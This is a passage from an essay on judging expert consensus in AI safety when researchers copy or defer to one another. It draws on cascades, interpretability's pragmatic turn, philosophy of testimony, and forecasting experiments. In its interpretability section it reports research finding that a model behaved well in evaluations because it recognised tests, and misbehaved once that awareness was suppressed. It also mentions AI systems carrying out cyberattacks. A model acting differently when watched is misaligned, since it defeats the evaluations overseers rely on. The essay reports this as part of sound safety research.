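A consensus that formed partly through copying can therefore still be correct. If four of five assessors copied the first, one assessment still supports their verdict. Similarly, someone who learned in 2025 that most believers in short timelines were repeating a few forecasters had good reason to ignore the number of believers and examine the forecasters' arguments.

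Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The AI researchers who expected a famous mathematics problem to remain unsolved until about 2054 were off by about 28 years, and nothing suggests that they had copied their dates from leading voices in AI safety. Averaging many opinions cancels errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that people share. Most of these researchers probably made the same error of expecting progress to continue at the pace they were used to.

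A cascade is not the best explanation for the views of the leading forecasters. Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Todd published reasons and probabilities, disagreed with one another, and changed their numbers as evidence came in. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The many people who repeat a date without having studied the subject are probably copying, but nobody has measured it.

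The 2025 swings in forecasts fit either explanation. Wiblin reports that in the second half of the year forecasts moved later than they had been before the reasoning models, even though test scores were rising quickly, according to Todd's figures. A small piece of public news can reverse a cascade, but it can also change the minds of thousands of people who judge it independently.

### Reading a model's internal workings

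*Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to find out how an AI model works by examining its internal calculations. Chris Olah did much to start the field at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021. Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, in his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided". Transformer quotes him as blaming "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He is not neutral, since he co-wrote a 2023 paper proposing a different way to study models from the inside.

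Transformer also quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in the older academic field of natural language processing, on the attractions of mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The demand for advisers had pushed some academics into the subject, even though researchers in their field complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignored mainstream academic venues and reinvented existing methods.

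Hendrycks describes leaders whose opinions other people adopt. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe students, professors and funders who would each have reason to choose mechanistic interpretability whatever they thought of its value for safety. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, the number of people who work on it is weak evidence of how many think it will make AI safe.

The team at Google DeepMind has explained why it adopted sparse autoencoders, one of the field's favourite methods. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list from a few components drawn from a large set. Researchers hope each component will stand for something a person can recognise. In 2023 Anthropic researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the method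 to find recognisable concepts in a small model.

The DeepMind researchers say they hoped to translate any of a model's activations into understandable terms, which would have made many other things easier. They spent much of 2024 on the method, mostly improving how accurately the components rebuilt the original activations. They now consider this a significant mistake, because nobody knew how useful a given level of accuracy was.

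The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built from the components of sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did badly at removing knowledge from models. They were good at revealing unexpected things, such as that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or place. The team did not think sparse autoencoders were useless, but it cut back its work on them because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

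This account fits influence better than a cascade. Anthropic's paper seems to have raised the DeepMind team's hopes, but the team then tested them and published the disappointing results, which gave everyone else new evidence. Hendrycks's explanation seems unlikely to apply to this team, because Google funds it. The explanation might still apply to students and small nonprofits, whose choices depend more on grants.

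At the start of December 2025 the team announced a wider change. It had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and would use whatever methods helped with specific safety problems. Nanda had already told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an experiment at Anthropic to explain why.

Anthropic's existing tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misbehaviour, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. A team under Jack Lindsey identified a pattern in the model's activations associated with knowing it was in a test, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put a lot of effort into, did no better.

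Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed course as well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss problems. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and the team wants to find out why.

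DeepMind's team announced its change of direction a year before Lindsey's post. If the whole field had been following Anthropic's leaders, Anthropic would probably have announced such a change first. Both teams said they had changed direction over the preceding year, so DeepMind's shift seems to have begun about a year earlier too. Each team gives reasons from its own work, but they have clearly learned from each other, since DeepMind's main example is an Anthropic experiment. They disagree about method. DeepMind's team recommends measuring progress against a practical task, and having one from the start unless a project is deliberately exploratory. It reports that Lindsey finds such tasks useful for a final check but not much help along the way.

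Not everyone has given up on the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models. A member of OpenAI's interpretability team, speaking personally, has defended it, and one reader thought it healthy for OpenAI and DeepMind to try different approaches. DeepMind's researchers agree that reverse-engineering is one bet among several and don't want everyone to stop working on it.

However, they have also called on other researchers to join them, so the new approach could spread by deference too. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it. Nanda's team also supervises projects in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, so many newcomers will be choosing a subject around the same time. A student who picks the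 new approach because Nanda recommends it is deferring as much as one who took up sparse autoencoders because Anthropic had. But the student can look up which of the DeepMind team's predictions failed and decide whether those failures justify the change.

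## What agreement is worth when judgments are not independent

The DeepMind team that took up sparse autoencoders was partly following Anthropic, but it also tested the method, and some of the results went against it. Much agreement among researchers is probably like this, partly copied and partly checked. The five-assessor calculation covered only the extremes, with odds of 69 to 1 for five independent verdicts and 7 to 3 for one verdict and four copies. For the cases in between, we need a way to work out how much new information a second opinion adds.

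### Agreement once the truth is fixed

Two judgments are *conditionally independent* if, given the truth, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 70% chance of saying a safety method works when it does. Their judgments are conditionally independent if Bob's chance is still 70% when Ann has said it works, and if, when the method fails, a mistake by Ann doesn't change Bob's chance of making the same one.

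The definition holds the truth fixed because good judges tend to agree anyway. The philosopher Zach Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. To detect copying, we should therefore look at whether they make the same mistakes more often than two unconnected people would, rather than how often they agree.

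In the cascade model that Bikhchandani and colleagues survey, people's private signals are conditionally independent but their choices are not. If the method works, Bob endorses it 85% of the time after Ann endorses it and 35% of the time after she rejects it.

The judgments of people who have read the same papers may or may not be conditionally independent. Suppose Ann and Bob learned statistics from the same textbook and then tested the same method on separate data. The textbook makes both of them better at testing it. Unless the textbook contains an error that affects these tests, it doesn't make them err on the same occasions, so their verdicts can still be conditionally independent.

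Suppose instead that the two assessors run no tests and both judge the method from one published experiment, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. Each assessor judges correctly 80% of the time when the experiment points to the right answer and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. But they are both right 53% of the time instead of 49%, and both wrong 13% of the time instead of 9%, because a misleading experiment often leads both to the same mistake. If both endorse the method, the odds that it works are about 4 to 1, compared with 5.4 to 1 for two independent assessors. The gap grows quickly with more assessors. If ten endorse the method after reading the same experiment, the odds are about 15 to 1, compared with about 4,800 to 1 for ten independent assessors.

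None of these readers has deferred to another, and in one of Barnett's examples the people have no contact at all. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from how they move their heads, and millions of other people tell it from how they strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. The teams that study emergent misalignment with shared questions and judges are in a similar position to the millions, though each team can also make its own mistakes.

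Barnett tests for this kind of dependence by asking whether someone who knew how the people worked could have predicted their agreement before hearing their answers. If that person could have been certain they would agree, the group's shared opinion counts as one opinion.

Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence than it would be between independent people, as when two people have complementary skills and so rarely make the same mistake. In Barnett's extreme case, two contrarians are each right five times in six but are never both wrong, so whenever they agree, they are right. Researchers from rival schools who look for holes in each other's work might be a milder, real example.

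### Gurus and their followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice who hears experts disagree should side with the larger number. His main counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To see what a follower adds, start with the odds that the leader's endorsement gives and multiply them by

P(follower agrees | leader endorses, method works) / P(follower agrees | leader endorses, method fails).

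A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. This is true of every additional follower, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru because they always give the same answers.

Even a follower who agrees with the leader only 80% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the leader is right or wrong, because the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong.

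A follower who notices 30% of the leader's mistakes and never rejects a correct claim will agree every time if the method works and 70% of the time if it fails. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the method works by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The table starts from even odds and compares different people who might agree with a leader who is right 70% of the time.

| Who agrees with the leader | Agrees if the method works | Agrees if it fails | Chance that the method works |
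|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | – | – | 70% |
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Follower who agrees 80% of the time regardless | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Follower who catches 30% of mistakes and rejects 10% of correct claims | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| Follower who catches 30% of mistakes and rejects no correct claims | 100% | 70% | 77% |
| Independent assessor | 70% | 30% | 84% |

If ten such followers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a mistake, and all ten agree with the leader, the odds that the leader is right are about 83 to 1. But if they would all notice the same 30% of mistakes, perhaps because they can all check the statistics and none can check the code, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one follower's, and the odds stay at 10 to 3.

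This also depends on followers speaking up. If half of those who notice a mistake keep quiet, the catch rate is effectively 15%, and one follower's agreement raises the probability that the leader is right only to 73%. These followers never reject a correct claim, so if one of them objects, the leader must be wrong. Real followers sometimes do reject correct claims, which makes a real objection weaker evidence, but it can still outweigh a good deal of agreement.

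A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose twenty people say the method works, all repeating one assessor, and four people who tested it separately say it fails. One of the four judgments cancels the assessor's, and the other three leave odds of about 13 to 1 that the method fails. Goldman gives the example of creationists and evolutionary scientists. He assumes creationists depend more on their opinion leaders, so they would not become more credible than the scientists by outnumbering them.

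The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices who don't know how experts reached their views may treat those experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. Goldman's view seems better for AI safety, given what is known about the field's shared forums, funders and founding texts.

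### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argued that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain that Coady's objection concerns what the novice learns about the leader. Goldman's calculation treats the leader's reliability as fixed. But people who can't forecast the weather may still be able to tell which forecasters are reliable, and if they can, their following a forecaster is evidence of her reliability.

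Suppose the novice thinks the leader is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The leader's claim is then 70% likely to be true. A follower who has looked at the leader's record, but not at the claim, would follow 90% of experts and 30% of guessers. Once the novice learns that the follower follows this leader, the chance that the leader is an expert rises to 75%, and the chance that the claim is true rises to 80%.

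If a second person has looked at her record separately and also follows her, the figure rises to 86%. More such followers can never raise it above 90%, because they provide evidence only that she is an expert, and experts are wrong one time in ten. If people follow her because she already has followers, as Benson-Tilsen warned, the later ones provide no further evidence even of her expertise.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. According to Barnett, she distinguished followers who exercise their own judgment from those who parrot. The first kind consider whether the source is reliable, watch for reasons to doubt it, and compare the claim with what they already believe. Lackey thought that such a follower's opinion counts for something even if it rests completely on the leader's. She agreed that a parrot's opinion counts for nothing, but thought this was because parrots are irrational and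 so not the experts' equals to begin with. She therefore saw no need for a general principle that dependent opinions add nothing.

Barnett accepts Lackey's examples but keeps the principle. If nobody could have been sure beforehand that a follower would agree, perhaps because the follower might have judged the leader unreliable, then the follower's opinion was not completely dependent, and the principle allows it to add weight. Suppose an onlooker already knows that a student, Chad, has checked Beth's record and decided to copy her exam answers. Chad's answer then adds nothing, but his good opinion of Beth is still evidence, and would be even if he missed the exam. The chicken example is a problem for Lackey's alternative, because the millions who judge by the strut are as rational as Dawn and their numbers still don't count.

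The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Everyone in the debate agrees that a follower known only to repeat the leader adds no evidence. Goldman had already said that a follower does add evidence if they hear the leader's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. In practice, the question is whether a particular follower would still have agreed if the leader had been wrong.

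Barnett also shows that the most accurate person in a group can add the least. Dawn, now a student, asks three friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the most popular one. If each friend is right 70% of the time, independently, Dawn is right 78% of the time. She is therefore the best choice for someone who can ask only one of the four, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard the other three.

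### How many judgments a hundred researchers are worth

When many people estimate a quantity, such as the year in which AI will be able to automate some kind of work, there is a simple way to measure what their agreement is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes, they compared the uncertainty that remains after consulting each group and solved for the number that makes the two equal. If n people's errors all have the same correlation r with one another, that *effective number of judgments* is

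n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Suppose that each person's error has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely the errors spread). The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of 1/m. The average of n correlated estimates has an error variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The two variances are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the number of independent estimates that the n correlated ones are worth.

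| Number of researchers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The value r can be read as the share of each person's error variance that everyone has in common. Averaging people's judgments cancels the rest of the error but not the shared part. A hundred researchers are therefore worth about nine independent ones if r is 0.1, and about three if r is 0.3. Adding more people never raises the figure past 1/r, which is 10 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. With r at 0.3, even the average of an unlimited number of people has a typical error 55% as large as one person's.

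How much another person's judgment adds depends on how correlated their errors are with everyone else's. If a hundred researchers have errors correlated at 0.3, adding another hundred like them raises the effective number of independent judgments by about 0.04. Adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are independent of theirs raises it by 1. Someone combining the hundred researchers' estimates with the outsider's should give the outsider 23% of the weight, rather than the 1% that a simple average would give.

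The formula assumes that the estimates are not biased in a known direction, errors follow a normal distribution, everyone is equally accurate, and every pair of people is equally correlated. It also requires knowing r. Some of these assumptions clearly fail in AI safety. For example, Clarke found clusters of forecasters who shared assumptions, so the correlation is presumably higher within clusters than between them. Nobody can measure r for claims about systems that don't exist yet, because that requires a record of questions with known answers. The figures of nine and three therefore illustrate how strong the effect is, but they are not estimates for the field.

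The correlation r may also change as a field grows. In Harel and colleagues' model of rational groupthink, people see one another's choices but not their evidence, and adding members increases the correlation so much that it cancels the gain from their extra evidence.

### Majorities and opinion leaders

People sometimes justify trusting a large majority with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right. If the votes are conditionally independent, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 such voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half of the time, the majority is less likely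 to be right than a single voter, and in a large group it is almost certainly wrong.

An opinion leader weakens this result because the voters who follow the leader are all wrong when the leader is wrong. Suppose the leader is right 80% of the time and each voter, judging alone, is right 60% of the time. Each voter follows the leader with some probability and otherwise votes on their own judgment.

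| Chance that a voter follows the leader | One voter is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 10% | 62% | 71% | 96% |
| 30% | 66% | 76% | 81% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Every voter becomes more accurate by deferring more. The group of five does too, because five independent voters are too few to do better than the leader. But the group of 101 loses 17 percentage points of accuracy when voters go from never deferring to deferring 30% of the time.

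When the leader is wrong, a voter who defers with probability q is right only if they use their own judgment and it is correct, which has a probability of 0.6 × (1 − q). If q is below one in six, this probability is above one half, and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right even when the leader is wrong. If q is above one in six, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, so a vote of ten thousand people is only as accurate as she is.

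The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) that the theorem can still hold when voters follow opinion leaders. The theorem requires votes to be statistically independent, and people can influence one another without violating that condition. Under some conditions, he argued, deference makes each voter more likely to be right while their votes stay independent, so the group is more likely to be right too.

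Deference can make a majority more accurate when voters follow different leaders. If five voters who are right 60% of the time each defer to a different leader, and the leaders are right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority's accuracy rises from 68% to 94%. When voters share a leader, it is harder to keep their votes independent. Their votes can still be independent given the leader's verdict, as they are in the table. But in the 30% row, each voter is right less than half of the time when the leader is wrong, so the theorem implies that adding voters in those cases makes the majority less accurate.

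Estlund's argument is a good reason not to dismiss a majority just because its members listen to prominent people. It is less reassuring about a field where many people listen to the same few. If a thousand people copy five independent leaders, with two hundred copying each, their majority vote is no more reliable than a vote among the five leaders.

### Whether people allow for repetition

An observer can use these calculations to decide how much to discount agreement. Experiments suggest that people often fail to discount it properly, and that this failure depends heavily on how hard the repetition is to see.

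In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had people read news articles that disagreed about a claim, such as whether Japan's economy would improve. Four articles took one side and one took the other. The four majority articles each cited a different primary source for some participants, and all cited the same one for others. Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the majority's conclusion in both cases, even when they had just said that a consensus based on several sources is more believable than one based on a single source.

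Being equally confident in a claim from four sources and a claim from one repeated source isn't necessarily a mistake, because the four sources may have relied on the same data. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this explanation in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*. When participants couldn't tell whether the sources were independent, the illusion of consensus appeared again. When the experimenters made the independence clear, participants gave more weight to the true consensus than to the repeated source. People can make this distinction, but not reliably from a list of citations, which is usually all that readers of a forum post or news article get.

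Economists have studied the same problem using numerical tasks that have a correct answer. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (2015), Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker gave each participant a private number and asked for the sum of that number and the private numbers of everyone who had gone before. In one version, participants went one at a time and saw all earlier answers. The right method is to add one's own number to the latest answer and ignore the other answers, since the latest one already includes all the earlier numbers. About 75% of participants did this. The rest showed *redundancy neglect*: they treated earlier people's answers as if each contained only new information.

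In another version, four people answered at once in each round. Those in the third round saw four answers from the second, each of which already included everything from the first. Someone who adds up those four answers counts the first round four times, and has to subtract it three times to get the right total. Dan had to make the same correction when Bob and Carol had both already heard Ann. Participants subtracted in only 35% of the cases where the need was most obvious, and in 16% of cases overall. Their answers were far too extreme, and they would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone before them.

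Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied a case in which one source feeds into several others. Participants estimated an unknown number in each of ten tasks. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. A control group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three reports, which averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively.

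Suppose A estimates 1,400 and the other three computers estimate 1,000, 900 and 700, for an average of 1,000. If those three each average their estimate with A's before reporting, the second group sees 1,400, 1,200, 1,150 and 1,050. Averaging these reports gives 1,200, because A now has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. If the four original estimates are independent and equally accurate, that average is only as accurate as the average of about 2.3 independent estimates. No information is lost, though, because doubling each of the other three reports and subtracting 1,400 recovers the original estimates.

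Many participants didn't make the correction, and their estimates leaned too far towards A's. Others made it fully or nearly so. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that most participants could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing the overlap and thinking it through. Participants' beliefs improved greatly when the experimenters drew their attention to the correlation and the independent estimates behind the reports.

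These participants had advantages that forum readers rarely have, because they knew exactly how each report was put together and that the original estimates were equally good.

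## How to tell copied agreement from independent agreement

Enke and Zimmermann told their participants that computer A's estimate had gone into the other three reports. When researchers agree, an observer has to infer who influenced whom from evidence such as citations, dated statements and survey answers. Any one of these can mislead, so it is safer to check several.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

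The most thorough example of tracing a belief to its sources comes from medicine. Many specialists in inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, thought that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the claim, and recorded which papers each one cited in support. He also noted which of the papers contained experimental data on it.

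A ranking algorithm similar to the ones search engines use identified the ten most authoritative papers. Only four had data, and all four came from one laboratory. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from separate laboratories, studied 35 patients in total and reported no affected fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the other seven. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to papers with data. The laboratory that wrote them had also published two of the six papers that weakened or contradicted the claim, and it never cited one of those two again.

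Greenberg also counted citation paths. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. By 2007 the literature contained 220,553 paths supporting the claim, and 95% of them ran through four review articles by one research group. Paths multiply much faster than papers, so this figure describes how the citations were connected, not how many scientists believed the claim. Some statements also grew stronger as authors repeated them. Early papers suggested that β-amyloid might build up before other damage appears, and later papers cited them as if they had shown it.

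Greenberg thought this might be an information cascade. But many of the authors may never have heard of the contrary data, and most had none of their own to set aside. They look more like Bob when he copies Ann because checking takes effort.

Tracing citations shows how well a community has supported a claim, but a poorly supported claim may still be roughly true. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two figures through more than 3,500 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these numbers contained original data, and 60–80% of citation paths ended in a document that had no data or didn't mention the number. Puy and colleagues recalculated the figures from the available data and got 18–50% for crops and 45–90%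 for water. Both original figures fall inside these ranges, but nobody had good grounds for stating them so precisely.

In AI safety, the same exercise would need every post, paper and talk that makes a given claim, along with its links. It would miss a lot, because researchers also learn things in offices and at parties. The people who repeated Hassabis's forecast in 2018 would have left almost no citations. A researcher may also cite a famous post out of courtesy after checking the claim independently. Asking researchers who they first heard a claim from would fill some of these gaps, and so would a habit of naming the people they defer to.

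### Taking a source away

Once someone has mapped the sources, they can remove one and see what is left. Removing the four review articles from Greenberg's network would eliminate 95% of the supporting paths. In a simulated network, Greenberg amended the supportive statements to also acknowledge contrary papers that had equivalent content and were available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too.

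To test whether a belief depends on one source, a researcher should remove the underlying data or assumption, because removing a single document can make the belief look better supported than it is. Suppose five reports on AI timelines use the same estimate of how much computation a brain performs. Removing one report leaves four others, but they all depend on that estimate. The test can also make a belief look less well supported than it is. Authors often cite one convenient source for something they could have supported in other ways, so the researcher should ask them what they would rely on if that source turned out to be worthless.

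People who keep repeating a claim after its source has been retracted may have independent support for it, or they may not have heard about the retraction. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* traces the citations of a December 2012 *Nature* paper, which reported that blocking a certain protein prevents one kind of cell death. The journal published a retraction in February 2014, after several groups had failed to reproduce the result. In September 2015 a senior author's website still listed the paper without mentioning the retraction. Two later papers by other scientists suggested that the original result might have been right.

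A similar test is possible when a leading voice changes their mind. Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). If people who had shared his earlier optimism became alarmed within days, and could give no reason except that he had, they had probably copied their optimism from him. Checking this would require their estimates from before and after his warning.

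People can follow a leader's reversal because the leader gave good reasons for it. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, it published the disappointing results, and a reader who checked them and then changed course was not deferring. Followers who changed course after hearing only the headline are therefore better evidence of deference. People who keep the old view may also be deferring, to another leader who still holds it.

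### Before and after people talk

The best evidence that hiding other people's answers improves a group's judgment comes from Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. Users could open a page showing everyone else's forecasts before making their own, and the site recorded who had looked. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) examined 2,147 earnings announcements and found that users who had looked gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average of all forecasts became less accurate as more people looked.

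Users may have looked at other forecasts only when they knew little. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site in 2015 that hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users. They paired each of these "blind" forecasts with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see the other forecasts. Across 103 announcements, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the paired forecasts 62 times. This advantage is modest, but chance alone would produce one at least as large only about one time in forty. Individually, the blind forecasts were again slightly less accurate.

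Users made a forecast without seeing anyone else's, then could revise it right away after seeing the others. In a pilot with 13 announcements, the average of the blind forecasts clearly beat the average of the revised ones ten times and lost twice. The same people made both sets, so the difference came from what they saw before revising.

The experiment convinced Estimize, and from November 2015 it hid other users' forecasts from each user until they had made their own. Estimize's average forecast had beaten Wall Street's 57% of the time before the change, and it did so 64% of the time in the following year. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, since other things may have changed too, and the gain was small and uncertain for companies with more than thirty forecasts. Users could also still see Wall Street's forecast, so their own forecasts were not fully independent.

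*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a long-running dispute in which some researchers think that seeing other people's answers helps people ground their own, while others fear that it leads to herding. A group can get independent judgments and still learn from each other's answers if it records everyone's judgment before they talk.

Comparing researchers' estimates from before and after they talk also helps to explain their agreement. If five researchers have each moved from even odds to 70%, they should be almost 99% sure after comparing notes if they ran separate experiments, but still 70% sure if they all read the same one. If their estimates start anywhere between 40% and 90% and all end close to the most senior person's original figure, they have probably deferred to that person.

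People who move toward a senior person's view may have good reason to, since that person may have had the best evidence and explained it well. But a group whose confidence jumps from 70% to 99% after discussion may have counted the same evidence more than once, thinking it was separate. The hardest thing to get is a record of what people thought before others influenced them. Attendees at the 2026 summit on existential risk had received a reading list, and most alignment researchers have heard their colleagues' views for years. People's first answers are therefore most useful on new questions, such as whether a result that nobody has discussed yet will replicate.

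### When opinions moved

The timing of a change in opinion may show whether researchers were weighing new results or following a prominent person's statement. Checking this requires dated opinions from many people and a record of the results and statements that came out between those dates.

New results and leading researchers' statements usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell which of them people are responding to. Da and Huang addressed this problem on Estimize, a site where users forecast company earnings, by using share prices as a rough sign of the news. They identified influential users by how often others viewed their pages, and found that these users were no more accurate than anyone else. When influential users raised their forecasts for a company while its shares were falling, the final average forecast tended to be less accurate, because later users had followed them against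 the news.

Someone studying AI safety could look for similar mismatches, such as a well-known researcher expressing optimism in the same month that audits of new models uncovered unexpected failures. If colleagues became more optimistic too, they were probably following the researcher. But leaders sometimes know about results nobody else has seen, as Leike did when he wrote his internal memo in 2025, so a statement that seems to contradict the news may be the first public sign of newer evidence.

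Timing can also show why people spoke without showing why they believe what they said. In the same week as Christiano's warning, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor presented both statements as support for an Anthropic researcher's warning. The researcher's warning probably explains the timing. To learn whether it also changed the two men's estimates, one would have to compare those estimates with their earlier statements.

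### Reasons, and guesses about other people

People who judged independently should often be able to give different reasons. A researcher can ask each person separately for the strongest reason for their view and the evidence behind it. The researcher can then count the distinct pieces of evidence, treating five reasons that all depend on one dataset as one.

People can give a reason they never relied on, as Benson-Tilsen did when he justified his work on decision theory. They can also describe separate evidence with the same popular phrase. Collecting explanations takes effort, and people need some incentive to write careful ones. *Tell Me Why* (2025) addresses this problem and compares explanations with the demanding benchmark of combining everyone's stated beliefs without asking for reasons.

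Another approach is to ask people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to agree. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) do this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. If 60% say yes, and 90% would have said yes had Philadelphia been the capital, the average prediction for "yes" will fall between 60% and 90%. "Yes" then gets fewer votes than people predicted, so "no" wins. Asking people how confident they were would not have helped, because both groups were about equally confident.

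Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and made 14% fewer on general knowledge. It doesn't need anyone to learn the right answer later, so it could be useful for claims about AI systems that don't exist yet. If 80% of alignment researchers said a technique would work, but on average they predicted that 90% would say so, the method would select the minority's answer.

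The “surprisingly popular” method has been less impressive for forecasts. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on American football, basketball and the 2018 US elections. Among students predicting football games, the method was right 51% of the time and a majority vote 54%. Among the students who knew most about football, the figures were 60% and 59%. The method also did slightly better than a majority vote among knowledgeable people in the other two studies, but a statistical model from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three.

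Prelec and colleagues say the main limit of their method, which picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, is that it can find the answer that best fits the evidence people have but can't supply evidence that nobody has. If every available test misses a flaw in an AI system, no survey will reveal it. The method also fails in a complete cascade, where everyone endorses a safety technique and expects everyone else to, because no answer is then more popular than predicted. Surveyors then have to ask people about their own results, which the cascade has hidden.

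People can also misjudge their peers' views for reasons unrelated to the truth. The alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues overestimated how many of their peers expected artificial general intelligence within five years, so "not within five years" was the surprisingly popular answer. But if they overestimated only because people with short timelines post more on forums, the result is not evidence about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

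Some related methods estimate how far a shared source has pulled everyone's answers. Suppose a famous report forecasts an AI milestone in ten years, while many researchers' private evidence points to twenty on average. If everyone gives the report and their own evidence equal weight, the average forecast is fifteen years. Each researcher in the survey also predicts the others' forecasts. They know the others have read the report too, and their own forecast is their best guess at what the others' private evidence shows. Their predictions therefore average 12.5 years, halfway between ten and fifteen.

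*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes multiplying the average forecast by three and subtracting twice the average prediction. Here that gives 3 × 15 − 2 × 12.5 = 20 years, which matches the private evidence. A simple average would stay at 15 however many people answered. The formula is exact here only because people gave the report half the weight. If they had given it three quarters, the average forecast would be 12.5 years and the formula would raise it to about 16, still short of 20. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the subject, reports that methods like these have so far produced mild gains on real data.

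### Agreement between people who differ

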